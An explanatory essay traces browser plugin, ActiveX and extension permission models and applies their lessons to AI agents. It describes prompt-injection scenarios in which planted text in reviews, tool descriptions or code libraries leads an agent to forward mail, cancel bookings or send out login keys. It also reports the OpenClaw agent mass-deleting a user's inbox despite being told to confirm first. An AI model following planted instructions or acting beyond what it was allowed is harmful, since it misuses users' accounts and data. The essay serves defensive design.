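# What browser plugins and extensions teach about permissions for AI agents

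## Plugins, extensions and agents

Browser plugins and extensions are programs from outside developers that add features to a web browser. The Flash player, which for years showed video and games on web pages, was a plugin. An ad blocker is an extension. An AI agent, a newer kind of program, is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, over many steps, to finish a task for a user. It might read a mailbox, fill in forms on websites or run commands on a computer. Anyone who installs one of these programs lets someone else's software act with the user's access, and somebody has to decide how much of that access the software gets.

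Browser makers have had to decide how much access to give outside code since 1995. At first they let it reach everything the user could reach, and after years of attacks they restricted its access. Agent developers now face similar choices, sometimes at the same companies. Google, for example, makes both the Chrome browser and an agent that works in it.

A permission model for any of these programs is the set of rules that determine what the program may do, who gives it permission, when, and how that permission ends. Least privilege is the principle that a program should get only the access it needs to do its job.

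### Plugins and extensions

A plugin is a native program, meaning machine code for a particular operating system, that the browser loads to show content it cannot show itself. According to IDRsolutions' *What Chrome 45 dropping NPAPI plug-in support means*, the idea came from Adobe, where John Warnock and Allan Padgett wanted PDF files to open inside the Netscape Navigator browser. TidBITS's *Netscape Announces Navigator 2.0* (1995) listed PDF documents, QuickTime video and Macromedia Director animation among the content that plugins would let the new version display.

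Netscape described the mechanism in a November 1995 specification. When the browser started, it listed the plugins on the computer and the data types each could handle. When a server sent data of a type the browser did not recognize, the browser looked for a matching plugin, loaded it and passed it the data, usually with a part of the window to draw in. That copy of the plugin disappeared when the user left the page. One stated goal was the "maximum degree of flexibility for plug-in writers", and nothing in the specification limited which files a plugin could open or which other programs it could start.

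So a plugin had all the access of the person using the computer. Google's *NPAPI Plugins* documentation from 2009 warned developers that plugin code had the user's full permissions and ran without a sandbox, an enforced enclosure that limits what a program can reach. The company that wrote the plugin mostly controlled what it did. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Plugins*, a 2009 position paper by Grier, King and Wallach, pointed out that each plugin set and enforced its own security policy. Flash, for example, kept its own version of cookies in its own files, and users needed a special tool to see or delete them. An attacker who took over a plugin through a flaw in its code also took over the only thing enforcing the policy. Users had little information for deciding whether to trust a plugin. Linux Journal's *Netscape Plug-Ins* advised readers who could not inspect the source code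 that they would have to trust the supplier, and that a listing on Netscape's own web page carried no warranty.

Hackaday's *NPAPI And The Hot-Pluggable World Wide Web*, from January 2026, still defends plugins. It calls the security concerns overblown, arguing that a plugin is little more than a shared library, a file of ready-made code of the sort that most desktop software uses. The writer also needed a plugin to find devices on a local network, which scripts in a browser cannot do properly. But the comparison with desktop software leaves out how a plugin starts. A person decides to open a desktop program, whereas any website could make the browser load an installed plugin by sending the right type of data, and the site's owner chose what the plugin had to process.

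An extension is a package, today mostly JavaScript, that adds features to the browser through interfaces the browser controls. *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (Carlini, Felt and Wagner, 2012) describes the extension system Google introduced in 2009. Each extension comes with a manifest, a file that lists the access it requests. An extension that reads bookmarks has to request access to them, and one whose main part fetches data from a website has to name that site. The browser refuses sensitive access that is not on the list. An extension therefore works with the access the user has inside the browser, and the browser's maker decides what access a developer can request.

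Somé (2019) notes in *EmPoWeb* that extensions can read and write user data on any web application and can access browsing history and cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. An extension with permission for every site could read its user's webmail without accessing any files on the user's disk.

People confuse plugins and extensions because users add both to a browser, and Netscape wanted plugins to be "indistinguishable to the user" from built-in features. Even some security researchers once used the words as synonyms. The Tangled Web's *Content Rendering with Browser Plug-ins* makes the usual distinction that a typical plugin displays new file formats, while an extension adjusts how the browser presents content it already supports. Mozilla's glossary entry *Plugin* adds that developers distribute extensions as source code and plugins as binaries.

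In practice, the distinction between plugins and extensions was less clear. A Chrome extension could contain a plugin, and Carlini and colleagues put the share that did at 1.4%. Older Firefox extensions had as much access as plugins. In *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, Barth, Saxena and Boodman (2010) found that these extensions ran with the user's full privileges and could read and write arbitrary files, though 88% of the 25 popular ones they studied needed less access. Chrome adopted the design they proposed in response. For permissions, a program's name matters less than the access it runs with and whether anything outside the program limits that access.

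### Agents, and a flight to book

An agent also works with the user's access, but that access can cover the browser, the computer and any number of online accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 that runs on the user's machine. It is most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life, including their inbox and calendar, programs, the web, and chat apps such as Signal and WhatsApp.

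It is harder to say who controls an agent than who controls a plugin or an extension. The company that trained the model shapes how it tends to act, the software around the model determines which tools it has, and the user supplies the task. The text an agent reads while working also affects what it does, because the agent chooses its next step based on what it has just read, whereas an extension's code largely fixes in advance how it will use its access.

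A user might ask an assistant to book a flight to a conference in Lisbon for under 300 euros. The assistant has access to the user's mail, a payment card and a travel site where the user is logged in. It looks up the conference dates in the mailbox, compares fares, enters the passenger's name and the card number, and buys the ticket. The job requires only reading one or two messages, making one payment below 300 euros and making one booking. But the assistant's access also allows it to read years of correspondence, charge the card up to its limit and cancel other trips. Least privilege would mean limiting access to what the job requires, which is difficult here because nobody knows before the search which messages contain the dates.

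A tool call is a single action by an agent. The model writes a short structured text that names a tool and fills in the details, then ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. In the example, the assistant makes a tool call when it sends the travel site a request to book one seat on a given flight with the user's card. The software that carries out the request is a natural place for a check, because it can run the check before the action happens.

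The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that lets agents find and use outside tools. A travel company could publish its search and booking functions once, and any compatible assistant could use them to book the Lisbon flight. Olvera (2025), in *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*, recounts that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024 for the narrow purpose of connecting Claude's desktop app to local files and simple tools. Within a year people were using it for email, calendars and payment services, and its maintainers were still adding authentication, which lets a service check that it is giving the right party access to the right account. The plugin interface grew in much the same way. According to Grier and colleagues, Netscape's interface began as a way to display new kinds of content, and plugins later gained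 unlimited access to the browser's internal structures.

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops one website from reading another's data. An origin is roughly a site's address, made up of the protocol, host name and port. If the user has the travel site open in one tab and webmail in another, the policy stops scripts on the travel site from reading the mail. Mozilla's *Same-origin policy* calls it a critical security mechanism, and much of what people do in browsers depends on it, such as banking in one tab while reading strangers' pages in another.

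All three kinds of program can get around this rule. Plugins had their own network policies, and Grier and colleagues describe web developers using Flash to fetch data that the browser would have denied to a script. Somé notes that extensions are not subject to the rule. Agents have to cross between sites to be useful. Parker (2025) acknowledges this in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, giving the example of collecting ingredients on one site and filling a shopping cart on another. The flight assistant carries dates from the mailbox to the travel site, which is the kind of transfer that the browser forbids the sites to make themselves.

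That makes prompt injection serious. It is text placed in a page, file or tool result that an agent follows as if it were an instruction. A hotel review on the travel site might tell any assistant that reads it to forward the user's bank statement to a stranger's address. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the problem arises because current language models do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. The user's request and the review reach the model as one stream of text. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added AI agents and concluded that in several of them the same-origin policy is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

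### What a permission model has to settle

Any permission model, for a plugin or for the flight assistant, has to specify what the permission covers, who decides, when they decide, who enforces the decision, and how a grant ends.

Permissions can be broad or narrow. Plugins got access to everything, so there was nothing to choose. Chrome's extension permissions cover specific browser features and websites. Google's design for its agent, as Parker describes it, separates sites the agent may only read from sites where it may also click and type. In the flight example, the agent could have read-only access to webmail and full use of the travel site, so a planted instruction to forward a message would fail. This separation doesn't help if the user also wants the assistant to email the itinerary to a colleague.

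Possible decision-makers include the user, the program's developer, the browser's maker, an employer's IT department and, more recently, another AI model. They have different information. The user knows that the trip is to Lisbon, but probably not what a particular command will do.

Someone who grants access at installation has to guess how it will be used later. Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ* describes an alternative called activeTab, which lets an extension read a page only after the user invokes the extension on it. Google applies a similar idea to its agent, which is supposed to pause for the user's approval, or leave the last step to them, before it completes a purchase or sends a message. A user booking the flight would then see the actual fare before paying.

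A decision also needs something to enforce it, and an instruction to an agent can fail to do that. Krebs on Security recounts how Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began mass-deleting her inbox anyway. Her rule was only an instruction to the model, and evidently nothing outside the model blocked the deletions. When Chrome's agent signs in to a website, by contrast, the browser's password manager supplies the password after the user confirms, and the model has no direct access to it. Text on a web page therefore can't get the model to reveal a stored password that it never received.

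A user can end an extension's permissions by uninstalling it. Ending an agent's permissions is harder, partly because the agent can act faster than the user can stop it. Yue could not use her phone to stop the deletions and had to run to the computer. Revoking access also does not remove what the agent has already read. Olvera observes that mail or documents opened to an assistant enter the model's working memory and remain there after use, so disconnecting the mailbox after the flight is booked only prevents further reading.

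### From Netscape's interface to automated approval

The ways of adding features to a browser have changed several times since 1995. Microsoft (1996) announced ActiveX, its technology for active content such as animation and video, with immediate support from more than 100 companies. Chrome's extension gallery opened to beta users in December 2009 with over 300 extensions (Chromium Blog, *Extensions beta launched, with over 300 extensions!*, 2009). By Mozilla's account, plugins went out of use between 2016 and 2021, and no major browser supports them today.

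The changes have come faster with agents. At first, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked its user to approve every file write and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes an alternative, offered from March 2026, in which an automated check allows or blocks each action. Less than five months later, the company made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Agents went from a common connector for tools to automated approval by default in under two years, whereas fourteen years passed between Netscape's plugin interface and Chrome's declared permissions.

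| Date | Event | Who decides what the program may do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1995 | Netscape specifies its plugin interface | The plugin's maker, once the user has installed it | Netscape |
| March 1996 | Microsoft announces ActiveX | The user, who accepts or refuses code from a named publisher | Microsoft |
| December 2009 | Chrome's extension platform opens in beta | The developer requests permissions, and the user accepts them at installation | Chromium Blog; Carlini and colleagues |
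| 2016 to 2021 | Browser makers phase out plugins | The browser makers, for all users at once | Mozilla |
| November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP | Whoever connects a tool to the agent | Olvera |
| December 2025 | Early browser agents: Google sets out safeguards for Chrome's, then in preview | Automated checks choose the relevant sites, and the user confirms sensitive steps | Parker |
| March 2026 | Anthropic introduces auto mode as an option in Claude Code | An automated check, if the user switches it on | Anthropic |
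| August 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code on Pro, Max and Team plans, and in late October in most Claude apps | An automated check, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise | Anthropic |

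## Full access for code from a named publisher

Users had to install Netscape plugins themselves, but O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode* describes Microsoft's ActiveX controls as plugins that the browser downloads and installs automatically. A tag in the web page gave the control's location, and Internet Explorer fetched the control, loaded it into its own memory and ran it. A control in machine code could use any function of the operating system, and most PCs had no easy way to audit what it did.

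People had long downloaded and run programs by hand, but *A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security* (Hopwood, 1997) points out that they read web pages far more often and expect to read strangers' pages safely. Microsoft therefore needed a rule for deciding which ActiveX controls could run. It chose Authenticode, which uses digital signatures to identify the publisher of a piece of code.

### From signature to full access

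A publisher first needed a certificate from a certificate authority, a company such as VeriSign that checks identities. Microsoft's *Proposal for Authenticating Code Via the Internet* (1996) described two kinds. An individual would pay about $20 a year and could complete the application online in less than an hour. A company would pay $400 to $500 and had to prove its identity and have a record with the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet. Both had to pledge not to distribute software that they knew, or should have known, was harmful. The certificate tied the publisher's name to a public key, and the publisher kept the matching private key secret.

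Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions About Authenticode* (1996) describes how a publisher with a certificate signed its code. The publisher ran the finished code through a hash function, which reduces a file to a short digest that changes if the file changes. It then encrypted the digest with its private key and attached the result to the file along with the certificate. When a user downloaded the file, Windows decrypted the digest with the public key and compared it with a new digest calculated from the downloaded code. If the two matched, the code was exactly what the holder of the private key had signed.

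The user then saw the name of the software, the publisher and the certificate authority, and could accept or refuse the software. The user could also choose to accept everything from that publisher in future without being asked. At the default setting, "high", Internet Explorer 3.0 blocked unsigned code. At "medium" it warned the user and let them decide, and at the lowest setting it ran everything without a warning.

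The user made only one decision, based on the publisher's name, and it gave the control access to everything on the computer. ActiveX controls, in Hopwood's words, "either have full permissions or do not run at all". According to O'Reilly, the browser checked signatures only when it downloaded a control, and a control already on the disk had unrestricted access.

### Microsoft's case for accountability

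Software in a shop has a box and a brand, and a company that sells harmful programs loses customers. Microsoft argued that code on the internet was anonymous because it had no box or brand. It wanted publishers to answer for bad code as readily as they took credit for good code, because it considered accountability "an effective deterrent to the distribution of harmful code".

Microsoft's Internet Explorer ran Java applets, small programs in the Java language, inside a sandbox. The company's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) called the sandbox the right approach in many cases, but said that many useful programs need more access than it allows. Brad Silverberg, a senior vice president at Microsoft, repeated the point in a letter in the RISKS Digest (1997), an online forum on computer risks. He predicted that many Java applications would also have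 to leave the sandbox, and noted that Sun and Netscape were planning code signing too.

Silverberg was right about signing, and Li Gong, Java's security architect at Sun's JavaSoft division, replied in the RISKS Digest of 5 March 1997 that both companies had already shipped it. The two camps therefore agreed that some code needs more access than a sandbox gives, but they disagreed about whether trusting a publisher had to mean giving its code full access. Gong challenged Microsoft to explain how to set up Windows 95 so that a control could read and write in only one directory, a restriction for which ActiveX had no setting.

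It was also unclear how responsible publishers were for the code they signed. Microsoft's proposal described the pledge as legally binding, and Authenticode's chief designer, Bob Atkinson, argued that signing meant taking explicit responsibility for the code. But Microsoft told developers in its FAQ that signing "does not imply liability" and only identifies the publisher.

### Exploder and the Quicken transfer

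On 17 June 1996 the programmer Fred McLain posted Exploder, a control that shut down Windows 95 and, on machines that allowed it, turned off the power. By 23 August he had signed it with an individual certificate from VeriSign. Authenticode worked as intended, since the certificate and the name on it were genuine. Microsoft replied that users now had proof of who had published the control and could take action against him.

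VeriSign revoked the certificate after several weeks of argument, on the grounds that McLain had broken his pledge. O'Reilly reports that this had little effect at first, because Internet Explorer 3.0 could not check whether a certificate had been revoked. Version 3.0.1, released soon afterwards, added this check. Supporters of ActiveX said the system had identified a hostile publisher and contained the damage.

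McLain's control was easy to trace, though, because he used his own name and it visibly turned off the computer after ten seconds. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, described a harder case in the RISKS Digest. Suppose a disk is erased a few seconds after the user accepts a control. That control may be responsible, or another one, downloaded three days earlier, may have been set to wait. The evidence was erased with the disk, and the attacker could have planted any that survives. O'Reilly adds that Internet Explorer kept no audit trail of the controls it had run. Full access therefore weakened the accountability that was supposed to justify it, because a hostile control could change the records needed to trace it.

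The Chaos Computer Club, a group of hackers from Hamburg, showed on German television on 28 January 1997 what a control could do with full access. Weber-Wulff explains the method in *Electronic Funds Transfer without stealing PIN/TAN* (1997). The control looked for Quicken, a popular personal finance program, and added a transfer to its list of pending payments. The next time the user sent the list to the bank, they entered their PIN and a valid one-time transaction number. These authorized the whole batch, so the bank carried out the extra transfer too, without the control having to steal either code.

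Silverberg answered that the control was unsigned, so Internet Explorer would have blocked it at the default setting. That is a fair reply, and it makes the demonstration weak evidence against signatures. In *ActiveX used as hacking tool*, Wingfield (1997) thought users could easily accept an unsigned control out of laziness or frustration with the warnings, but only those who had lowered the setting would have had the choice. The demonstration is better evidence of the risk of full access, because a signed control could have reached the same payment list. The bank's check did not stop the added transfer because the user completed the check without knowing about the transfer. Weber-Wulff's students considered requiring a separate number for each payment, but rejected the idea because banks issued only 50 numbers at a time and many small companies paid their bills in batches.

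### IntraApp and the confused deputy

Unlike the controls from McLain and the Chaos Computer Club, IntraApp was not written to cause harm or to show that it could. It was a signed control from a small software company, and a working demonstration version was available in Microsoft's ActiveX gallery for several months. It let employees start programs from a page on their company's internal network by choosing an icon and clicking "Run". A configuration file specified the icons, captions and programs, and the web page specified the address of that file.

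Hopwood noticed that any web page could do this, including an attacker's. The attacker could write a configuration file that displayed a harmless-looking icon and caption but started a program of the attacker's choice. A visitor would see a valid signature from IntraApp's author, accept the control and click the button. IntraApp would then run the attacker's program with the visitor's full access. Hopwood called the control "insecure despite working exactly as designed".

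Computer scientists call this a confused deputy, a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate access. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at the computing company Tymshare. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

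Hardy did not think a check for that file name would have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there could be legitimate. The compiler had one permission from the customer and another from the company, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call this arrangement ambient authority, meaning access that a program has because of the user it runs as, without asking for any particular item. On Unix, for instance, a program opens a file by giving only its name, and the system checks whether the user running the program may open it. Anyone who can influence the name can therefore influence which file the program uses its access to open.

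Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not trick the compiler into writing to it.

IntraApp had the same flaw as the compiler. Its power to start programs came from the user, its instructions came from whatever page had loaded it, and the signature identified neither the page nor its owner. Hopwood proposed authenticating the page together with the control, over an encrypted connection. A visitor to the attacker's site would then have seen the attacker's certificate instead of the IntraApp author's.

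### Labels that authors gave their own code

Microsoft had anticipated that a web page might misuse someone else's control, and left it to the control's author to say whether this was a danger. An author could mark a control "safe for scripting", which let scripts on any page call its functions in any way. A related label, "safe for initialisation", let any page set its starting parameters. IntraApp had the second label, so an attacker's page could supply its own configuration file without a warning to the user.

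Nobody checked these labels. They recorded the author's opinion of how the control would behave when a hostile stranger chose its inputs, and even an honest author could be wrong. Hopwood found that several controls in Microsoft's gallery, including some from Microsoft and other well-respected companies, crashed when a page passed them very long parameters. Such a crash doesn't prove that an attacker could take over the control, but it often indicates a type of programming error that attackers exploit.

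In the RISKS Digest, Kevin McCurley described another gap. For several weeks, a page on his DigiCrime site had been running a control that Microsoft had signed and published on its own home page. Visitors saw Microsoft's certificate the first time, but the control ran without notice if they returned or had already been to Microsoft's page. Someone could approve a control because of its publisher's reputation, and a different site could use it weeks later.

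The tools that agents use through MCP also come with descriptions from their own makers. The server supplies each tool's name and a description in ordinary language. Since its March 2025 revision, the MCP specification has also allowed optional hints, for example that a tool only reads data or may delete something. It tells developers of agent software to treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

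That warning is sound, but a trusted server can still give a wrong hint. Suppose the flight assistant skips confirmation for any tool marked as read-only, and a travel company marks its fare search that way. If the search also places a 24-hour hold on a seat, the mark is wrong, even though the company meant no harm. A correct hint can also mislead. A tool that fetches hotel reviews only reads, but it can bring a planted instruction into the assistant's prompt. The tool's description adds a risk that ActiveX labels did not. Those labels were simple flags for the browser, but the model reads the description as text, so a malicious server can put instructions in it.

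### How attackers used plugins with full access

In 1997 most of these dangers were still hypothetical. McCurley wrote that nothing like his scenario had happened yet, partly because few people used ActiveX. Ten years later there was a long record of flaws. Grier and colleagues cite figures from the security company Symantec showing 476 reported vulnerabilities in browser plugins in 2007, compared with 163 in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari combined.

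The gap may have been smaller than that. Ramzan (2008), in *Threat Landscape 2008*, gives counts for each half of 2007, and for Internet Explorer, Safari and the Mozilla browsers these add up to 226. On those figures plugins had about twice as many reported flaws as the browsers, not three times as many. Ramzan also shows where the flaws were in the second half of the year:

| Plugin technology | Vulnerabilities, July to December 2007 |
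|---|---|
| ActiveX controls | 190 |
| QuickTime | 19 |
| Java | 13 |
| Flash | 11 |
| Windows Media Player | 4 |
| Adobe Acrobat | 1 |
| Mozilla browser extension | 1 |
| Total | 239 |

ActiveX accounted for about four in five. The comparison is a little unfair because a great many companies made ActiveX controls, while Flash was one company's product. But relying on so many publishers was also a weakness of the permission model. Every publisher whose control a user accepted had to write code that could withstand hostile input, and a mistake by any of them exposed the whole computer.

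IBM's *X-Force 2008 Trend & Risk Report* gives some evidence of how often criminals used these flaws, which counts of flaws do not show. It describes "continued mass exploitation" of browser flaws, especially in ActiveX controls, and a rise in attacks through PDF files and Flash towards the end of the year. Even security software from a reputable publisher could put users at risk. In April 2008, AusCERT's *Symantec Norton Internet Security 2008 multiple vulnerabilities in ActiveX control* warned that flaws in a control belonging to Norton Internet Security could let a remote attacker run code on the user's machine.

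Fixing a signed control was difficult too, because the publisher could release a corrected version but could not withdraw the faulty one. Hopwood pointed out in the RISKS Digest that the old version's signature remained valid, so an attacker could keep a copy and serve it to anyone who did not already have the new version.

Attackers used Flash and Java heavily in the early 2010s. In March 2011 the security company RSA disclosed a break-in that started with an emailed spreadsheet containing a Flash exploit. In April 2012 the Russian antivirus company Doctor Web reported that more than 550,000 Macs had Flashback, malicious software that spread through a Java flaw when people visited infected web pages. In January 2013 the US government's computer emergency team advised people to disable Java in their browsers because of another flaw. Java applets were supposed to stay in a sandbox, but the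 Java plugin, like other plugins, enforced its own restrictions, so an applet that escaped had the user's full access.

### An assistant in the user's accounts

An agent that works in a logged-in browser has ambient authority over the user's accounts. When the flight assistant opens the travel site, the login cookie makes the site treat each click as the customer's own. The assistant does not have to show specific permission to book a flight to Lisbon.

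This could make the assistant a confused deputy. A hotel review might contain an instruction to cancel the user's other bookings. If the assistant follows it, whoever wrote the review has used the user's access, just as the attacker would have done through IntraApp with a configuration file. A model will often ignore a planted instruction, whereas IntraApp ran whatever its file listed. But the travel site can't distinguish a cancellation the user wanted from one that came from the review.

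*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from Semgrep, a company that sells code-security tools, applies Hardy's story to agents and recommends capabilities as the solution. This could work well for the purchase. The user, or software acting for the user, could give the assistant a payment authorization that is valid once, at this travel site, for up to 300 euros. A planted instruction could then make the assistant buy the wrong flight, but not spend more or pay anyone else. Access to the mailbox, which the assistant has to search, is harder to limit this way.

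Microsoft's argument for accountability is stronger for agents in some respects. The largest providers are well-known companies with much to lose, which was not true of everyone with a $20 certificate. The software that carries out tool calls can also keep a log that the agent cannot change, so the evidence need not disappear as Felten described. For the cancelled trip, however, the log would show the user's own assistant acting through the user's login. It might include the review that caused the cancellation, but its author could still be impossible to find.

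A valid signature means that the program has not changed since the publisher signed it, and that the user has a known company to complain to and ask for a correction. It helps most when the user already knows whom to trust. Platt complained in *Trustworthy Software* that people were usually looking at an unfamiliar company's site and wondering whether to try its software, and that the Authenticode dialog did nothing to help them decide.

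Identifying the publisher also doesn't prevent the harm that programs from different publishers can do together. Brent Laminack gave an example in the RISKS Digest. One control displays a menu of the commands on a computer and saves the list in a file. Another runs housekeeping tasks on a schedule and, by coincidence, reads its tasks from a file with the same name. It runs the listed commands in turn, opening the word processor and the spreadsheet and then formatting the hard disk. Both controls have done exactly what their publishers promised. The same problem can occur whenever an agent passes one tool's output to another. A mail tool can correctly find a message containing a private letter, and a booking tool can correctly enter the text in a form that goes to an airline.

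## Sandboxes and boundaries between websites

A signature identifies a program's publisher, but once the user accepts the program, it can do anything the user can. Isolation limits the damage hostile code can do, even after the user has agreed to run it. If Internet Explorer had run McLain's Exploder control in a sandbox, the control could not have turned off the computers of people who accepted it.

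People confuse isolation with permission because browsers use them together. A permission allows a program to do something, and isolation makes a refusal effective. Chrome can refuse an extension access to the user's bookmarks because the extension has no other way to get them. A plugin could open the bookmarks file on the disk without permission. Even an isolated program can misuse whatever the sandbox lets it reach.

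Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe browser security as relying on the sandbox around web content and on the same-origin policy. The sandbox did not confine plugins at all. Agents that work in a browser put more strain on the same-origin policy.

### Separate processes, Pepper and Native Client

Early plugins ran inside the browser's own process (a running program and its memory), so when Flash crashed, the browser crashed too. Chrome ran plugins in separate processes from its release in 2008, and Firefox began doing so in 2010. This kept the browser running after a plugin crashed but did little to stop attackers, because the plugin's process still had the user's full access to files and programs.

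Chrome already treated web pages more strictly. It displayed them in processes with almost no rights, and a page that needed to save a file had to go through the main browser process, which could refuse. Plugins called the operating system directly, so a sandbox that blocked those calls would have broken them.

Google therefore designed a new plugin interface, Pepper. Plugins written for Pepper drew on the screen, played sound and fetched data through the browser, so Google could sandbox them without breaking them. But developers first had to adapt each existing plugin to Pepper. Adobe and Google adapted Flash, and Chrome for Windows switched to the sandboxed version in August 2012, nearly seventeen years after Netscape's specification. After that, an attacker who took over Flash in Chrome also needed a flaw in the sandbox to reach the user's files.

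Native Client, which Google turned on in Chrome in 2011, let web apps run machine code, as ActiveX had, but it examined each program's instructions before running it. It rejected the program if any instruction could call the operating system directly, or if the program could jump into the middle of an instruction and so run something the check had missed. The program also had to stay within its own region of memory and use Pepper for anything outside it. With Authenticode, users had to trust the code based on its publisher's name, but Native Client checked the code itself, so they did not need to know who had written it.

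These sandboxes protected the computer, but they did not limit what a program could do with data it was supposed to receive. Flash still applied its own rules about which websites could exchange data.

### Extensions in two parts

An extension is harder to confine than a video player, because its purpose is often to read and change web pages. Chrome divided each extension into two parts. Content scripts run in web pages, while the core extension runs in a separate process, holds the permissions listed in the manifest and does not work on pages directly. In the original design, a content script could only change the page it was on and send messages to its core. Security engineers call this division privilege separation, and it is meant to expose only the part with fewer privileges to hostile pages.

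Chrome also protects the content script from the page. The two share a document, but each has its own JavaScript functions and variables, an arrangement called isolated worlds. A hostile page therefore cannot replace a function that the content script calls.

Carlini and colleagues tested how well these protections worked in the 50 most popular extensions in Chrome's official directory in June 2011 and 50 others chosen at random. They looked only for mistakes by honest developers, because malicious extensions need different defenses. The researchers used each extension while watching its network traffic, fed it hostile data and traced its source code to see where outside data could run as code. They then built attacks to confirm the flaws.

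They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of the 100 extensions. Popularity was no protection, since 22 of the popular extensions had a flaw, compared with 18 of the random ones. Some extensions had flaws in more than one place:

| Location of the flaw | Extensions affected, of 100 | What an attacker could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Core extension | 27 | Everything the extension had permission to use |
| Content script | 3 | The page, and whatever the core did in response to messages |
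| A website the extension changed | 17 | The user's data on that website |

Isolated worlds are a major reason the number in the middle row is low. Developers often inserted outside data into a page in a form that let it run as code, and this mistake caused 20 of the 50 flaws in core extensions. Six extensions had the same mistake in their content scripts, but there the inserted code ran with the page's rights, not the extension's.

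The mechanism did not stop a page from faking a click. Google's own Voice extension turned phone numbers into links and asked the user to confirm before placing a call. But it put the confirmation box in the web page, so a hostile page could fake clicks on both the link and the box and place a call from the user's account. Agent developers face the same problem, because a confirmation protects the user only if neither the page nor the agent can answer it.

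Privilege separation was harder to judge, because isolated worlds worked so well that it was rarely needed. The researchers asked what would happen if isolated worlds failed. They examined the messages between the two parts in 61 extensions whose content scripts had no known flaws. In 62% of them, an attacker who controlled the content script would have gained none of the core's permissions. In the other 38%, the core would have used some or all of its permissions on request. Separation adds little protection if the core acts on every message from the content script. AdBlock's content script, for example, could send its core the name of a function to run. The developer intended this for a fixed set of functions, but an attacker could have used it to run any code.

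Permissions made about half of the core flaws significantly less severe. Of the 27 extensions with such flaws, 44% would have given an attacker access to every website the user visited, and 15% would have given nothing useful. None of the flaws exposed the whole computer, partly because the sample excluded four extensions that contained plugins, which none of these protections covered.

Chrome's designers had concentrated on hostile websites, but 44 of the 50 core flaws came from scripts or data that the extension fetched over an unencrypted connection. Someone on the same public Wi-Fi could change them before they arrived. Carlini and colleagues calculated that mandatory bans on scripts fetched without encryption and on inline scripts, meaning code mixed into the text of a page, would have prevented 47 of the 50 flaws. The bans would have broken 80% of the extensions, but developers could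 have repaired all of them. The researchers advised against banning all unencrypted data requests, because that would have permanently disabled features in 14% of the extensions.

The researchers wanted the bans to be mandatory because developers had not used the optional protections. Of the 100 extensions, 31 had a flaw because their developers had not used an encrypted connection where one existed or had not inserted plain text as text, though neither step required expertise. After the researchers warned 32 developers, 19 fixed their extensions, but some of those extensions later acquired new flaws. Chrome 18 made a slightly stricter set of bans mandatory for extensions that used its new features.

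The numbers are old, and encrypted connections are far more common now. The finding about optional protections matters more for agents, because several defenses researchers propose for them depend on website owners or developers choosing to take part.

### Sandboxes for coding agents

A coding agent runs commands on its user's computer, so without a sandbox it has much the same access as a plugin. Operating systems include tools to limit that access. Claude Code, for example, can use Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, or bubblewrap, a Linux tool that starts a program with a restricted view of the system.

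When the model issues a command, the agent's software has the operating system run it under restrictions, which also apply to any other program the command starts. Typically, the command can write only in the project's folder and can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each address against a list.

Suppose a file in a downloaded code library contains a planted instruction to copy the user's private login key and send it to a stranger. The model may follow the instruction, but the command fails if the sandbox blocks access to the key or the stranger's server is not on the list of allowed servers. The sandbox needs to restrict both file and internet access, because an agent with open internet access could send out any file it can read, and one with open file access could change the settings of programs that run outside the sandbox.

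The sandbox also has to let the agent work. Programmers download packages and publish code, so the list of permitted addresses tends to grow. If the list includes a code-hosting site, an agent could upload stolen data there. An agent could also put harmful code in the project folder, and the user might later run it outside the sandbox.

None of this would help much with the flight assistant, because the things it could damage are in the user's online accounts, not on the computer. When it forwards a private letter or cancels another trip, it sends an ordinary request to a website where the user is logged in. Limiting that harm requires a boundary between websites.

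### Site lists for Chrome's agent

For each task, Chrome's agent gets new lists of read-only and read-writable websites, which Google calls Agent Origin Sets. Parker explains that the model that plans the task proposes sites, and a gating function checks whether each is relevant. A hostile page can influence these proposals because the planning model reads web pages, but it cannot give the gating function instructions directly, since that function does not see page content.

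For the Lisbon trip, the lists would ideally contain only the user's webmail as read-only and the travel site as read-writable. If the travel site shows an advertisement from an unrelated origin in an embedded frame (a page displayed inside another page), the browser does not pass the advertisement's text to the model. If a hotel review contains an instruction to open the user's health insurance account, the planning model may propose that site, but the gating function should reject it as irrelevant to a flight.

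Other sites are harder to classify. Many card payments end on a verification page run by the user's bank, so a bank can be relevant to booking a flight. Chrome separately asks the user before its agent visits certain sensitive sites, including banks. It also checks new sites during the task, using a variant of the model that reviews the agent's actions. An agent can leak data by opening a web address that contains the data, so when the model writes an address itself, Chrome lets it open only known public addresses.

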